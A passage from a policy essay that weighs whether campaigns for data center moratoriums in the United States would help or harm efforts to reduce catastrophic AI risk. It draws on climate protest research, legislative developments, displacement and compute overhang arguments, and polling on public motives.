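The moratorium is a radical demand, but Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez are pursuing it using only conventional tactics. They introduced a bill, and their allies hold rallies and attend zoning meetings. The experiments suggest that their proposal would do little for more moderate advocates of AI safety. Simpson and colleagues suspect that the general public judges activists more by what they do than by what they ask for. Legislators may react differently because they read bills as part of their job, but the experiments did not include them.

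Even the finding about tactics may not hold up well outside the experiments. Participants read about the two groups in quick succession, which, as Simpson and colleagues point out, makes people more likely to contrast them. With more time in between, a bad impression of the radicals might make people think worse of the moderates too.

A real-world test came in November 2022, when Just Stop Oil, a British group that opposed new oil and gas projects, spent a week disrupting the motorway around London. Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024), in *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations*, surveyed 1,415 people before and after. Greater awareness of Just Stop Oil was associated with greater support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate group, within two weeks. But the campaign was national news, so there was no comparable group that it could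 not have reached. Someone who began following climate news for another reason might have become both more aware of Just Stop Oil and more supportive of Friends of the Earth.

A much larger experiment found no such benefit. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* reports on 8,001 French citizens who read about a peaceful march, an office occupation, a transport blockade or damage to infrastructure. The extreme actions did not raise support for a moderate group. They lowered support for the activists and for policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies, and more extreme actions caused larger drops. Two smaller studies in Australia and Britain also found that disruption reduced support for the activists, but found no loss of support for the wider climate movement or its cause, according to Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests*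 (2025).

The effect of a radical flank on moderates also depends on people's politics and on time. *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes* (Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 2,376 German news articles and more than 225,000 reader comments. It compared Last Generation, which blocked roads, with Fridays for Future, which mostly held authorized marches. In the month after a burst of coverage of Last Generation, articles became more favorable to Fridays for Future. Comments on left-leaning news sites did too, while comments on right-leaning sites became more hostile. These patterns disappeared over longer periods. A radical flank may therefore help moderates for a few weeks, mainly among already sympathetic people, and reduce their support among opponents.

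Radicals can also draw attention without controlling what people learn from it. Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026) found in *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil’s civil disobedience* that Just Stop Oil received far more British press coverage than Greenpeace or Friends of the Earth. Factiva, a news database, most often classed the articles as civil unrest, followed by crime or legal action. In the *Daily Mail*, which covered the group most, nearly a third of the articles contained the word "eco-zealots." Still, the group made new oil and gas licenses a more prominent issue, and politicians had to respond. It did not turn the public against climate policy, but it did little to raise awareness of climate change, which was already very high in Britain.

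### Whether the moratorium has moderates to help

Leicht argues that the usual argument about radical flanks does not apply to the moratorium because there is no moderate wing to benefit. He says a flank works when moderates share the radicals' broad goals and propose gentler means. The moderate Democratic senators Mark Warner and John Fetterman rejected the whole idea within hours of the bill's introduction, with phrases such as "idiocy" and "China First," rather than proposing a gentler pause. A recent AI proposal by another Democratic senator, Elissa Slotkin, hardly seemed to him to concern the same issues. He also fears that condemning the moratorium will become the easiest way for politicians to show that they are not against technology.

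His other objection is that moderates, if they did listen, would probably borrow the popular complaint about jobs from the movement against data centers and leave out the fear of catastrophe. Safety advocates would then have helped put a different problem on the agenda. A climate activist, by contrast, can welcome almost any measure that cuts carbon, whatever its sponsor's reasons.

The first objection seems too strong. Moderates do not have to be friendly to the radicals to benefit from them. Simpson and colleagues note that a moderate group may gain by openly distancing itself from the radical one. Leicht wants transparency rules, whistleblower protection and independent audits of AI companies, followed by targeted laws wherever the audits find problems. By his own definition, supporters of that plan who worry about catastrophe are a moderate wing, and they could tell a nervous senator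 that the plan is the sensible alternative to a construction ban. But senators who merely denounce the bill do nothing for AI safety, so somebody has to put such a plan before legislators as an answer to catastrophic risk while the moratorium is in the news.

The published reply to Leicht's essay defends the signal on other grounds. It argues that demanding a pause might spread awareness of the danger and build support for any policy that addresses it, whereas Leicht treats the demand as if it could only build support for weaker pauses. The reply predicts that if fear of extinction becomes politically powerful, the compromise policy will be some form of control over computing power enforced through the chips themselves. It also argues that a movement against AI is growing whatever safety advocates do, so they should join it and try to steer it.

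Leicht agreed that the movement would grow anyway, but he worried less about its effect on AI policy in general than about what would happen to concern about catastrophe once people associated it with that movement. He thought safety advocates might be strong enough to damage their own reputation but too weak to win something as demanding as a treaty. The other side replied that this requires an oddly precise amount of influence. They argued that if safety advocates have little sway over the movement, they can do little harm by joining it, and that an idea as obvious as stopping AI would have spread without them.

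That response leaves out the fact that a group's influence can vary by audience. A small group of researchers might have no power over the wording of a popular bill and still lose the trust of the few officials who used to take their calls. The climate experiments can't show whether this is happening to AI safety advocates.

The climate evidence gives some support to the hope of raising awareness. Just Stop Oil could add little to public awareness of climate change because nearly everyone in Britain already knew about it. If fewer people have thought seriously about a catastrophe from AI, a campaign has more room to inform them. But it would have to keep talking about that catastrophe, and some allies would rather talk about something else. In *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders (not the senator) applaud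 the local opposition but call the concentration of wealth and power in AI companies the greatest existential risk facing society. They regard much of the companies' talk about safety as marketing and want campaigns to stop adopting it. People who heard about data centers from them would come away less concerned about superintelligence.

### A bargaining chip

Some supporters of a moratorium do not want to keep it. *Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight*, in the socialist magazine Jacobin, says a moratorium "isn't the end goal" and calls it the only leverage people have to bring AI under democratic control. Its argument is that AI companies want to build quickly and lose money with every month of delay, so a government that can stop construction can demand rules in return for letting it resume.

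How much a county can demand in exchange for lifting a ban depends on the companies' alternatives. Suppose that waiting for the ban to end would cost a developer $50 million, while building in another state would add $10 million to its costs. The developer would accept new rules that cost it up to $10 million, but would leave if they cost more. Extending the ban would not let the county demand more, because leaving would still cost the developer $10 million.

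A national moratorium would give its supporters more leverage than a state one, because a company would have to build abroad to escape it, rather than in another state. If moving abroad were easy, the moratorium would win few concessions and do much of the damage Leicht predicts from displacement. Both problems would shrink if moving were slow and expensive. So an advocate can't consistently assume that companies are unable to move when estimating what they would concede, but accept that they could move when defending the need for a treaty.

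Companies can also fight. According to Schneier and Sanders, local campaigns seem to succeed mostly against early-stage, speculative projects, many of which might never have gone ahead, while well-funded projects tend to overcome opposition. In Saline Township, Michigan, which has about 3,000 people, officials voted to reject a data center backed by OpenAI and Oracle. The developers sued, and the township settled on terms that let construction proceed. The Trump administration has also signaled that it is willing to override state objections and use federal land. This weakens the threat, especially from a small town that cannot afford a long lawsuit.

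Leverage also requires supporters who will hold out for a good deal. Nathan Small, who chairs the New Mexico House budget committee, backed the Oracle and OpenAI campus early on and helped negotiate a provision that cleared the way for it, according to KRWG. He now supports a moratorium while the state considers "really strong" rules, and says he changed course after hearing constituents' concerns about electricity prices and water. Micaela Lara Cadena fears that such converts will weaken the rules and that her colleagues will lose interest now that the election is over.

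The bill that worries her would require large data centers to pay for their own energy, use clean power, disclose their water use and provide enforceable benefits to local communities. Kristina Ortez, who is drafting it with the House majority leader, denies that it is a weaker substitute for a pause. Some of its requirements might apply to existing data centers, which a ban on new construction would not affect. Lara Cadena replies that voters "did not ask us for guardrails," because they don't want the data centers at all. Even strong guardrails are a poor substitute for the moratorium to a resident who shares Cadena's goal, but they could deliver exactly what a resident who wanted lower utility bills hoped to get from it.

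Crystal Brantley, a Republican senator, hasn't seen the text of the guardrails bill, but she has said that from what she has heard, it sounds like a starting point she could accept. If regulating data centers now looks like the moderate position in New Mexico, the demand for a ban may have helped, despite what the experiments found about radical demands.

How a pause ends affects how much its supporters can get for it. Ortez thinks writing the rules could take 18 to 24 months. If the legislature passed the 18-month moratorium under discussion, the pause might expire before the rules were ready, so developers would have a reason to stall. The governor-elect, Deb Haaland, has said her pause would last until the state adopts accountability measures. Developers would then have no reason to wait for it to expire, but an industry eager to build would press for any measures that met the condition,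 however weak.

Safety advocates face another difficulty, because most of their allies could be satisfied without any concessions on safety. Leicht points out that the groups concerned about jobs, wealth and the environment have larger constituencies and stronger lobbies than those concerned about catastrophe. He contrasts the moratorium with an earlier fight in which a similar coalition opposed federal preemption, a national law that would override state regulation of AI. That coalition could oppose a bill without agreeing on what should replace it, but ending a moratorium requires such an agreement. Companies can offer cheaper electricity and union jobs to some members of the coalition while refusing any limits on their models.

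A moratorium is therefore useful leverage for AI safety only if rules on AI models are among the conditions for lifting it and enough votes remain to keep it in place after the other demands are met. On paper, the federal bill meets the first requirement because it includes a review of AI products before release. None of the rules that KRWG describes for New Mexico concerns AI models, so a successful bargain there could give residents everything they asked for without reducing the risk of catastrophe.

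## Would a data center moratorium set AI safety back?

Leicht expects something worse than a bargain that leaves out AI safety. He thinks that campaigning for a pause, including one in the form of a moratorium, would probably raise the risk of catastrophe. His argument has four steps:

1. A pause makes people safer only if it is international and somebody enforces it.
2. A broad coalition against AI would pass the domestic part of a pause and postpone the rest.
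3. A halt in the United States alone would move computing power, money and talent beyond democratic control.
4. The likely result is therefore worse than no pause at all.

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, made an early form of this argument in a 2023 essay, when the debate was about halting work on models more powerful than GPT-4. Belrose distinguished the pause advocates wanted from the one governments would probably adopt, which would leave out some countries and all hardware research. Belrose predicted that developers would then rent machines abroad, the least cautious researchers would leave, and governments outside the pause would try to leap ahead. Belrose also opposed a global pause, arguing that the powers needed to enforce it could lead to permanent tyranny. Leicht's four steps don't depend on that objection, so someone could accept all of them and still want a global pause.

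### Whether a pause must be international

Leicht thinks the present course of AI is more favorable than it looks. Companies cannot improve their models much faster than they can add computing power, which gives people some time to react. Several private companies share the lead, so each has rivals to check it. Democracies control most of the supply chain for advanced chips. He doubts that conditions would be as good if AI development resumed after a halt.

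In the published reply, a critic who wants a pause to buy time objects that Leicht treats a pause like dealing a new hand of cards. The critic also doubts that current conditions are good, because competition among companies speeds up the race.

Leicht conceded that his essay had not developed this point well, and he gave his reasons for it in a response. AI companies depend on investors who expect construction to continue, so a halt would badly damage the companies, and some of their machines would go to other uses. But everybody would still know that advanced AI was possible. Others would look for a different route to it, perhaps one designed to go unnoticed by people who want a pause. Governments might lead that attempt, and it might not need the international supply chain that gives legislators leverage over AI today.

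This forecast holds only if the halt is long or frightening enough to ruin the present developers. The federal ban, which has no end date, might do that, but a ten-month pause in one county would not. Some leading developers also belong to companies such as Google, whose large profits from other businesses would probably let them wait. Finding a different route to advanced AI would take time, and advocates of a pause want that delay.

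The two sides also disagree about how dangerous the present course is. Suppose a halt led to a second attempt with a 40 percent chance of catastrophe. The halt would be harmful if the present course had a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, and helpful if it had an 80 percent chance. Leicht and his critic could therefore agree on everything a moratorium would do and still disagree about whether it was harmful.

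### What a coalition would pass

Leicht expects the coalition to drop the provisions that matter most for safety. For example, it might keep the construction ban but drop the export ban, or restrict the release of new models but not their use inside the companies that develop them. He also thinks elections would rush the process, because politicians who want to campaign on taking on big technology companies need a law before the presidential primaries, which is too soon to negotiate a treaty.

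His critic predicted that national security officials would oppose a halt that bound only the United States, and that the president would either veto it or try to make it international. Leicht replied that for that to happen, these officials would have to be strong enough to hold up a popular law during months or years of negotiation, yet too weak or uninterested to kill it. He also doubted that a movement able to persuade 60 senators, the number usually needed to pass a bill, would fail to persuade the president. The critic answered that a pause is such a large demand that it will succeed only if the public and the government come to believe that AI could replace humanity, and that people who believed this would want the pause to be international.

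Leicht had doubted that a data center moratorium would gain lasting support, and his critic accused him of assuming that the political climate would hardly change. So far the critic looks right about that. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 midterms. Within days, Sanders demanded a national data center moratorium, and Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona called for a pause in AI development from the first day of the new session, according to Business Standard's *Why Democrats' win in US midterms could spell trouble*. Later that month, leading and incoming House Democrats also called for a national moratorium, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026).

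A national ban is still a long way off. President Trump supports building more data centers. *Democrats' AI Spending Curtailment*, Heffernan's hostile commentary for investors, cites an NBC News projection of 54 Democratic senators and 44 Republicans, with two seats undecided. Even if every Democrat voted for the ban, it would need at least four Republican votes to reach 60 and at least 11 to override a veto. While Trump is in office, the campaign in Congress will most likely produce no law, neither the half measure Leicht fears nor the international pause his critic hopes for.

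In the states, the winners' demands fit Leicht's forecast better. Gina Hinojosa, the governor-elect of Texas, promised to stop all data center approvals until the legislature passed laws to protect Texans. According to National Memo's *Why A Moratorium On New Data Centers Makes Sense*, she and some other newly elected skeptics of AI want to make data centers benefit their communities rather than stop them entirely. But governors cannot negotiate treaties, so this is only indirect evidence about what Congress would do.

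The moratorium's supporters in Congress have also proposed a safety bill. In September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which deals with AI models directly. As Heffernan describes it, the bill would halt the training and modification of any system trained with 10²⁵ or more operations until a new federal department was fully staffed and had issued safety rules. It would also ban superintelligence permanently. Neither chamber has held a hearing on it.

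The new bill is evidence against the idea that a moratorium distracts its own sponsors from catastrophe. But it could also make the outcome Leicht fears easier to reach. Legislators who wanted only a construction ban could remove the safety conditions from the moratorium and pass it, arguing that those conditions belong in the new bill.

### Whether development would move abroad

Some construction would probably move overseas after a domestic halt, but that alone would not make the halt harmful. Suppose a share d of the canceled construction reappears in other countries, and each unit of computing power there is k times as dangerous as a unit in the United States. The halt then adds to the danger only if

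d × k > 1

For the halt to do net harm, computing power abroad would have to be more than four times as dangerous as at home if a quarter of the construction moved, or more than twice as dangerous if half moved. This calculation leaves out timing and much else, but it shows where the two sides differ. Leicht thinks that both the share that would move and the relative danger are high, since American voters and legislators would lose most of their control over the technology. His critic, who thinks it hardly matters which country wins the race, would consider computing power abroad about as dangerous as at home. Displacement could then make the halt harmful only if other countries built more than the United States had given up.

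A halt could also change who leads in AI even if no construction moved elsewhere. Chinese models have stayed only a few months behind the best American ones, according to Mint's *Data-centre slowdown*. In Reason's *AI Relies on Data Centers* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, suggests that the moratorium bill would hand China the lead.

The bill tries to address both dangers with an export clause that would deny AI hardware to countries without comparable laws. The clause could be powerful at first. Lacalle (2026) states in *Data Center Moratorium Madness Is Beijing’s Biggest Gift* that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. Lacalle opposes the moratorium and gives no source for these figures, but also identifies access to advanced chips as China's main constraint. If the clause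 held, American companies could not ship their chips to Malaysia or the Persian Gulf and continue their work there.

Leicht objects that the clause would weaken over time. Supply chains would move, and somebody could gather the chips already outside the United States in one place. Nat Purser, a policy advocate who wrote the critique in Asterisk, agrees that long-lasting export controls push other countries to make better chips of their own. She also objects to the clause's conditions, because a country might regulate dangerous models strictly and still not qualify for American chips if its labor or environmental laws fell short. Purser thinks the United States should use its influence over chips to get agreement on safety while that influence lasts. She does not object to strict chip controls themselves, and suggests that Congress could adopt them separately.

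Purser cites Singapore, which paused new data centers from 2019 to 2022, as evidence that construction would move. Building continued in the region, and Microsoft, Google and Amazon have committed billions of dollars to Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. The example is suggestive, but demand there was growing anyway, so some of those data centers would have been built without the pause. Singapore also could not stop the companies from taking American chips across the border.

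The Middle East is another likely destination. Purser cites a projection that its data center capacity will grow from 1 gigawatt to 3.3 gigawatts in five years. By comparison, developers have plans for nearly 390 gigawatts in the United States, according to Cleanview research firm figures reported by Heffernan. Many of those projects will never get built, but the Gulf states would still need a long time to replace a large part of American construction.

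Leicht's argument therefore applies best to a halt that lasts many years or one that lacks the export clause. Andy Masley, a writer known for disputing claims about the environmental harm of data centers, also fears advanced AI and doubts that the backlash against data centers will reduce the danger. But he thinks a national moratorium with strict export controls could possibly be good policy, and he calls this possibility the main way he could be badly wrong. Much of the case against the federal bill depends on whether the export clause, which few voters have heard of, would survive negotiations in Congress.

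### Local bans and how much they delay

Masley argues against state and local bans for a different reason. He suspects that they hardly affect AI progress, which would make them ineffective rather than harmful. Companies have enormous sums to spend, and a data center for training models needs little besides power and empty land. When one county rejects a project, others usually compete for it. Frontier training takes place at perhaps a dozen campuses, and Masley knew of no local ban that had stopped one.

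Supporters of a federal ban accept much of this. AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* points out that some developers respond to local resistance by moving to neighboring districts with weaker protections. Its example is a project that met opposition in Memphis and moved across the state line to Mississippi, close enough to affect the same people's air and water. The institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, sees this as a reason to impose the ban nationally.

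Existing data centers also keep running under a ban on new ones. Ireland froze new grid connections for data centers around Dublin in 2021. Last year data centers still used 23 percent of the country's electricity, almost as much as its homes, according to Tech Brew. They might have used more without the freeze, but it did not make Ireland a small producer of computing power.

In Aurora, Colorado, the city council voted unanimously on November 23 to stop reviewing new data center applications across much of the city until September 30, 2027, or until it adopted land-use rules. OutFront Magazine reported that residents learned days later that Microsoft had applied to build a data center of about 385,000 square feet a few hours before the moratorium took effect. The council had debated moratoriums in August and October, so developers had plenty of warning. Microsoft may have planned to build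 there anyway and only applied sooner because of the moratorium. The city also left land to the east open for data centers.

But opponents in Aurora did win something on the evening of the vote, when the mayor announced that another company, Vantage, had abandoned a 500-megawatt project that would have been the largest announced in Colorado. The announcement came after months of protest and before the moratorium could have had any effect. The cancellation could slow AI only if Vantage doesn't build the same capacity somewhere else.

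According to Masley, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan estimates that a one-year state ban on data centers would slow AI progress by about 5 to 10 hours. This assumes that nobody builds the blocked data centers elsewhere, so the real delay would be even shorter. Masley doesn't give the calculation behind the estimate. If AI progress depended entirely on new construction, and the state had a fiftieth of the national total, a one-year ban would delay progress by a fiftieth of a year, or about seven days. Narayanan's estimate is at least 17 times smaller. It would make sense if existing machines and better algorithms account for most progress, or if the state had very little construction to lose.

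Fifty such delays would add up to only 10 to 21 days. That sum is crude, because each further loss of computing power probably slows research more than the last. But if a year-long national ban delayed AI by only a few weeks, Leicht would be wrong that it would stop progress, and advocates of a pause would be wrong that it would gain much time.

As bans have spread, the claim that they only move construction has become weaker. In his August Noahpinion essay, *Banning data centers would blow up the U.S. economy*, the economist Noah Smith argues that a few state bans would not affect AI progress, because a data center in Texas works as well as one in New York. But Texas's Republican governor, Greg Abbott, had just paused grid connections and environmental permits for data centers, and Hinojosa, who beat him in November, promised to go further. Texas accounts for 25 to 30 percent of planned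 American capacity, according to Business Standard. Heffernan reports that Goldman Sachs estimates that from January, 45 percent of planned capacity will be in states led by Democrats who support moratoriums, although the bank expects the pauses to be short.

With so much of the country affected, developers would have fewer places to build, so the experience of single towns would be a poor guide to what would happen. The prospect of a ban could also speed up construction for a while. A Goldman strategist suggested that some companies might bring spending forward into 2027 to start projects before new rules take effect. If they did, a campaign for a moratorium could increase computing power in the short run, even if no moratorium followed.

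Masley also thinks that bans restrict the wrong part of the industry. He argues that they make AI slower and more expensive for ordinary users but do little to limit the training of new models, so the models would keep improving while the public had less experience of what they could do. But companies train and run models on similar machines, and revenue from users helps pay for training, so a company short of computing power might have to cut back on both.

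Companies could also respond by spreading their machines among smaller buildings, making frontier training harder for governments to detect. Heffernan cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that a training run needing 10 gigawatts could be spread over 23 linked sites. Epoch AI expects developers to build very large single sites first, but local bans would give developers a reason to use several smaller sites instead.

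### The compute overhang argument

A *compute overhang* exists when developers have access to far more computing power than they are using for AI. Once they put it to use, their models could improve suddenly. Belrose gave this as a main reason to oppose a pause in training. If chips kept improving during the pause, the computing power that a dollar buys would continue to double about every 2.5 years. After t years it would have grown by a factor of

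2^(t/2.5)

which is 16 after ten years and 256 after twenty. When the pause ended, developers could use all of that improvement at once. Researchers would have much less time to find and correct the faults of each new model before the next one arrived.

The effect of a short pause is modest, with the factor at about 1.3 after one year and about 1.7 after two. Belrose accepted that governments could also reduce the jump by lifting a pause gradually, but doubted they would manage a careful schedule under political pressure.

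Under a construction ban, unlike a training ban, developers could keep using every machine they have. Chips and algorithms would also keep improving while companies waited to build. Suppose that computing power would otherwise double every year, growing from 1 to 4 in two years, and that a ban holds it at 1 for that time. Even if companies could make up the whole difference on the day the ban ended, they would have no more computing power than if there had been no ban, though they would have acquired it more suddenly.

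Companies would need months or years to catch up on computing power after a ban. A 100-megawatt data center takes around 24 months to build in the United States, according to Lacalle, and companies could save only some of that time by ordering equipment and securing power during the ban. An overhang would make the ban harmful only if the faster growth afterwards did more harm than the delay did good. That depends on how people used the delay. Belrose feared that safety research would suffer in a pause because researchers would have no stronger models to test their ideas on, but companies could still train such models under a construction ban.

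Leicht's critic considers the overhang minor because AI systems will speed up progress far more once they can do research without people. Other advocates of a pause reply that a successful one would also stop improvements in chips and algorithms, and would last until there was a consensus on safety. This defends an ideal pause well, but it doesn't apply to the moratoriums that governments are adopting. Aurora's, for example, will expire next September whether or not AI is safer by then.

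### AI safety as a partisan cause

A moratorium could also harm AI safety through politics. According to Asterisk, a campaign led by progressives might turn AI safety into a left-wing issue just when it needs support from both parties, or it might push Republicans to think more seriously about how to govern AI. Purser doesn't predict which will happen.

The federal bills do look partisan. The House version of the moratorium has gained cosponsors since June and now has 20, all Democrats, according to Heffernan. All 12 House cosponsors of the superintelligence bill are Democrats too. Before the election, Common Dreams' *Democrats Should Get Behind a National AI Data Center Moratorium* (2026) called the issue a "golden opportunity" for the party to win big. Cohen (2026), in *2028 Democratic Hopefuls Take on Data Centers*, argued that opposing data centers could widen the party's appeal by uniting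 rural and urban communities. If the strategy succeeds, Republicans will have a reason to see calls for a pause as a political tactic against them.

Among voters, however, the opposition crosses party lines. Smith cites surveys for Heatmap News in which support for a nearby data center fell from 43 percent in August 2025 to 21 percent a year or so later, while opposition rose from 42 percent to 71 percent. The pause in Texas began under a Republican governor. After the midterms, Senator Josh Hawley urged fellow Republicans to act before they lost their majority, and his plans included a data center moratorium, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026).

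The election results help only a little in judging the danger. In a CNBC poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers an important or major issue in their choice, and 65 percent of those voters supported a Democrat for Congress. But Democrats did well generally, so the 65 percent means little without the share among other voters. Edwards (2026), in *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown*, cites a Newsweek analysis which found that the strongest supporters of faster data center construction were the most likely to lose their seats. That casts some doubt on Leicht's prediction that politicians could look reasonable at little political risk by condemning the moratorium. But the losses may reflect party more than policy, since Republicans lost heavily that day and their president had championed construction.

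None of this measures how people view AI safety itself. A Republican can oppose data centers because of electricity prices and still reject limits on AI models. The superintelligence bill is more direct evidence, and its lack of Republican cosponsors supports the pessimists' view. But a new bill's first cosponsors are often the sponsor's allies, and Sanders and Casar are both well to the left of their colleagues. A better test will be whether Republicans who have worked on AI safety stop doing so or start describing it as a Democratic project. Hawley, at least, has moved toward the moratorium since the election.

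### The toughest position on AI

Masley also worries about how voters would compare a candidate who wants heavy regulation of AI companies to prevent a catastrophe with one who wants to ban data centers. Voters would probably see the second as tougher on AI, even if the ban did nothing about dangerous models. A politician who supported the ban could take credit for acting. Anyone who then proposed rules for frontier models would be asking for a second AI law, and might look friendlier to the industry than the politicians who wanted to stop construction.

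This is the political form of the crowding out that Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein found in their experiments on climate policy. People with otherwise different politics make similar criticisms. Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* (2026) calls blocking data centers "a tempting shortcut" that will not bring AI under democratic control. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* argues that moratoriums can work only if officials use the time to gather data, make the industry more transparent and bring legislators, companies and residents together.

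Defenders reply that a moratorium gives governments time to write better rules. Garofalo and Adelson, in *What a Data Center Moratorium Can Buy*, list three decisions that officials cannot make properly while companies keep proposing new sites: whether to subsidize data centers, how to charge them for power and water, and how the public should take part in choosing locations. This is a sensible case for a pause, but it would not reassure Masley, because a government could settle all three without learning anything about the AI models the data centers run.

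The most prominent supporters of a national moratorium have not treated it as a substitute for other AI safety measures. In a single post the day after the election, Ansari asked for a pause on advanced AI, regulation of the industry and a ban on superintelligence. Sanders cited the environment and jobs when he demanded a moratorium, but he also accused technology companies of "threatening humanity's future." But these politicians already cared about catastrophe, and Masley is more concerned about the many others who might adopt only the popular part of their program. Candidates can campaign against the AI industry without any plan for making AI models safer, and progressives have won recent elections by turning the industry into "a new bogeyman," as the reporter David Weigel calls it in a quote in Semafor's *NY enacts data center moratorium*.

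The November ballot measures don't show whether a moratorium would satisfy voters. Edwards counted 41 measures on data centers in 10 states, and voters approved nearly all of those that proposed a pause or restrictions. In Ohio alone, at least 14 municipalities adopted them. Someone who voted against a local data center might also support federal rules for AI models, or might feel that the problem had been dealt with.

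Better evidence should come from the 2027 legislative sessions. Lawmakers in Texas, Oregon and New Mexico will decide what has to change before construction resumes, and some of them may also vote on laws about AI models. Masley's worry about substitution will have been right if supporters of the pauses vote for those laws less often than similar colleagues who opposed the pauses, and cite the pause as proof that they have already acted. The worry will look exaggerated if supporters vote for the laws more often than those colleagues do.

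## Backing a measure for reasons one does not share

A measure can serve its goal and still be objectionable because of how its supporters won. Suppose a data center moratorium lowers the risk of catastrophe from AI, but a state adopts it only because campaigners falsely told farmers that a data center would dry up their wells. The farmers may be safer as a result, but they voted to protect their wells, and campaigners who knew the claim was false used those votes for a different purpose.

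Anyone who judges actions only by their consequences would object to the lie only if it did damage later. Others would say the campaigners wronged the farmers whatever happened afterwards. That complaint is external to the goal of AI safety, since a dishonest campaign can be wrong without raising the risk of catastrophe. It becomes internal if the lie makes advocates lose something they need to reduce the risk, such as the trust of officials.

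The campaigners were wrong to lie. Having different aims from the farmers would not have been wrong in itself, because people with different aims often support the same laws.

### Agreement without shared reasons

In an *incompletely theorized agreement*, people settle on a result, and perhaps on a narrow explanation for it, without agreeing on the principles behind it. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1995) argues that legal disputes are usually settled this way. People who disagree about an abstraction move to something more specific. Two town councilors might vote for a lower speed limit outside a school, one because it would do the most good overall and the other because children have a right to safe streets. If they had to agree on the reason first, the limit might never change. Sunstein sees such agreements as a source of social stability and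 a way for people who differ deeply to show each other respect.

The councilors could explain their reasons to each other without losing a vote, but the farmers would withdraw their support if they learned the truth about their wells.

In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) proposed such agreements for AI policy. They saw a loose split between scholars concerned with present problems, such as biased algorithms, and those concerned with future systems that might threaten humanity's survival. They thought the two groups could cooperate on particular policies if their disagreement looked unlikely to end soon and the practical need was urgent. Both groups might support measures against AI-generated disinformation, for example, because a society needs reliable information to deal with either kind of problem. Their other candidates were limits on military AI, norms for research that others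 could misuse, and protection against opaque systems that shape what citizens believe.

Stix and Maas cite the scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s as evidence that unity helps. These scientists agreed on concrete policy goals and stayed in contact with officials and Soviet colleagues, which helped lead to the 1972 treaty limiting such systems.

Allies don't have to agree on why a measure is good, but each must believe that it does something they want. Both groups would expect all of the proposed AI policies to serve their own goals, but the data center moratorium is different. A resident who wants quiet and a researcher who fears extinction could reach an agreement of Sunstein's kind if the researcher thought a moratorium would reduce the risk. A researcher who thinks it would do nothing, or do harm, disagrees with the resident about whether the moratorium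 is worth backing, not just about why.

Stix and Maas also warn that these agreements can be brittle, because nobody has worked out their limits. Allies who back a moratorium would probably split over the condition for resuming construction. A quick agreement can also cut short a discussion that would have led both sides to a better policy, so an alliance formed around a construction ban might never discuss rules for AI models. Their remaining worry, that allies will agree on words too vague to act on, hardly applies to a ban on building.

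### What opponents of data centers are worried about

Polls can partly show how far the allies' reasons differ. Meyer's *The Backlash to the Boom* (2026) reports a Heatmap News poll from late May 2026 in which a majority of Americans said they would support a national moratorium in some form, and 55 percent were pessimistic about AI's effect on society. By August, opposition to a nearby data center had reached 75 percent in a survey of 2,045 registered voters, according to NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026).

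The May poll also found that 53 percent of Americans blamed data centers for rising electricity prices, up from 28 percent the previous August. The results do not show which of these attitudes led people to oppose construction, so a safety advocate who took the figures for a mass movement against AI could be mistaken.

Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (2026) is more informative about motives, because Gallup asked people in April to explain their views in their own words. Half of the opponents mentioned effects on water, power and other resources, 22 percent mentioned quality of life, and 16 percent mentioned noise and other pollution, according to Engadget's *Americans really don't want AI data centers close to their homes*. Fourteen percent said they disliked or distrusted AI, and 12 percent worried that it would replace workers. Masley points out that Gallup's categories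 may overlap, so the share who mentioned AI at all could be from 14 to 27 percent. The categories don't separate out fear of a catastrophe, but those who mentioned it must be a minority, and probably a small one.

People answer an open question with what comes to mind first, and they may have other reasons too. The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026), a survey of about 3,200 adults, used two kinds of question. When opponents explained their views in their own words, the most common words were "water," "resources" and "environment." When the researchers listed five possible factors, including AI development, close to 80 percent of opponents said they had considered all five. People readily agree that a listed factor matters to them, so the second result probably overstates the role of AI as much as the first understates it.

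A list can also leave out AI. In July, ARI's *Data Center National Polling* (2026) found that at least 73 percent of voters were concerned about each effect on its list, including electricity bills, subsidies, water and noise. The list did not include the risks of AI, so the poll cannot show whether voters would have been just as concerned about those.

People may also expect one effect from a data center but judge it by another. In a YouGov poll of 1,000 people in November 2025, about two-thirds expected a data center to raise local electricity prices. Yet concern about quality of life was twice as important in explaining whether people supported one, according to Axios' *Electricity rates aren't top concern about data centers, poll shows* (2026).

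CBS News's exit poll at the November midterms links data centers to AI more directly. Most voters thought AI did more harm than good, and those voters opposed data centers in their communities, while voters who expected AI to help society were more open to them. Opponents of data centers may therefore be receptive to someone who wants to talk about the dangers of AI. But either view could cause the other. A family angry about its electricity bill, for example, may come to dislike AI because of it. "Harm" can also mean many things. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply*, Americans were most negative about AI's effects on privacy, children's safety online and jobs.

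In the Annenberg survey, opposition to local data centers rose by 12 points after March, while expectations about AI hardly changed. This also makes it less likely that growing fear of AI explains the rise. A steady dislike of AI could still have contributed, if people who had felt it for years only now had a local data center to oppose.

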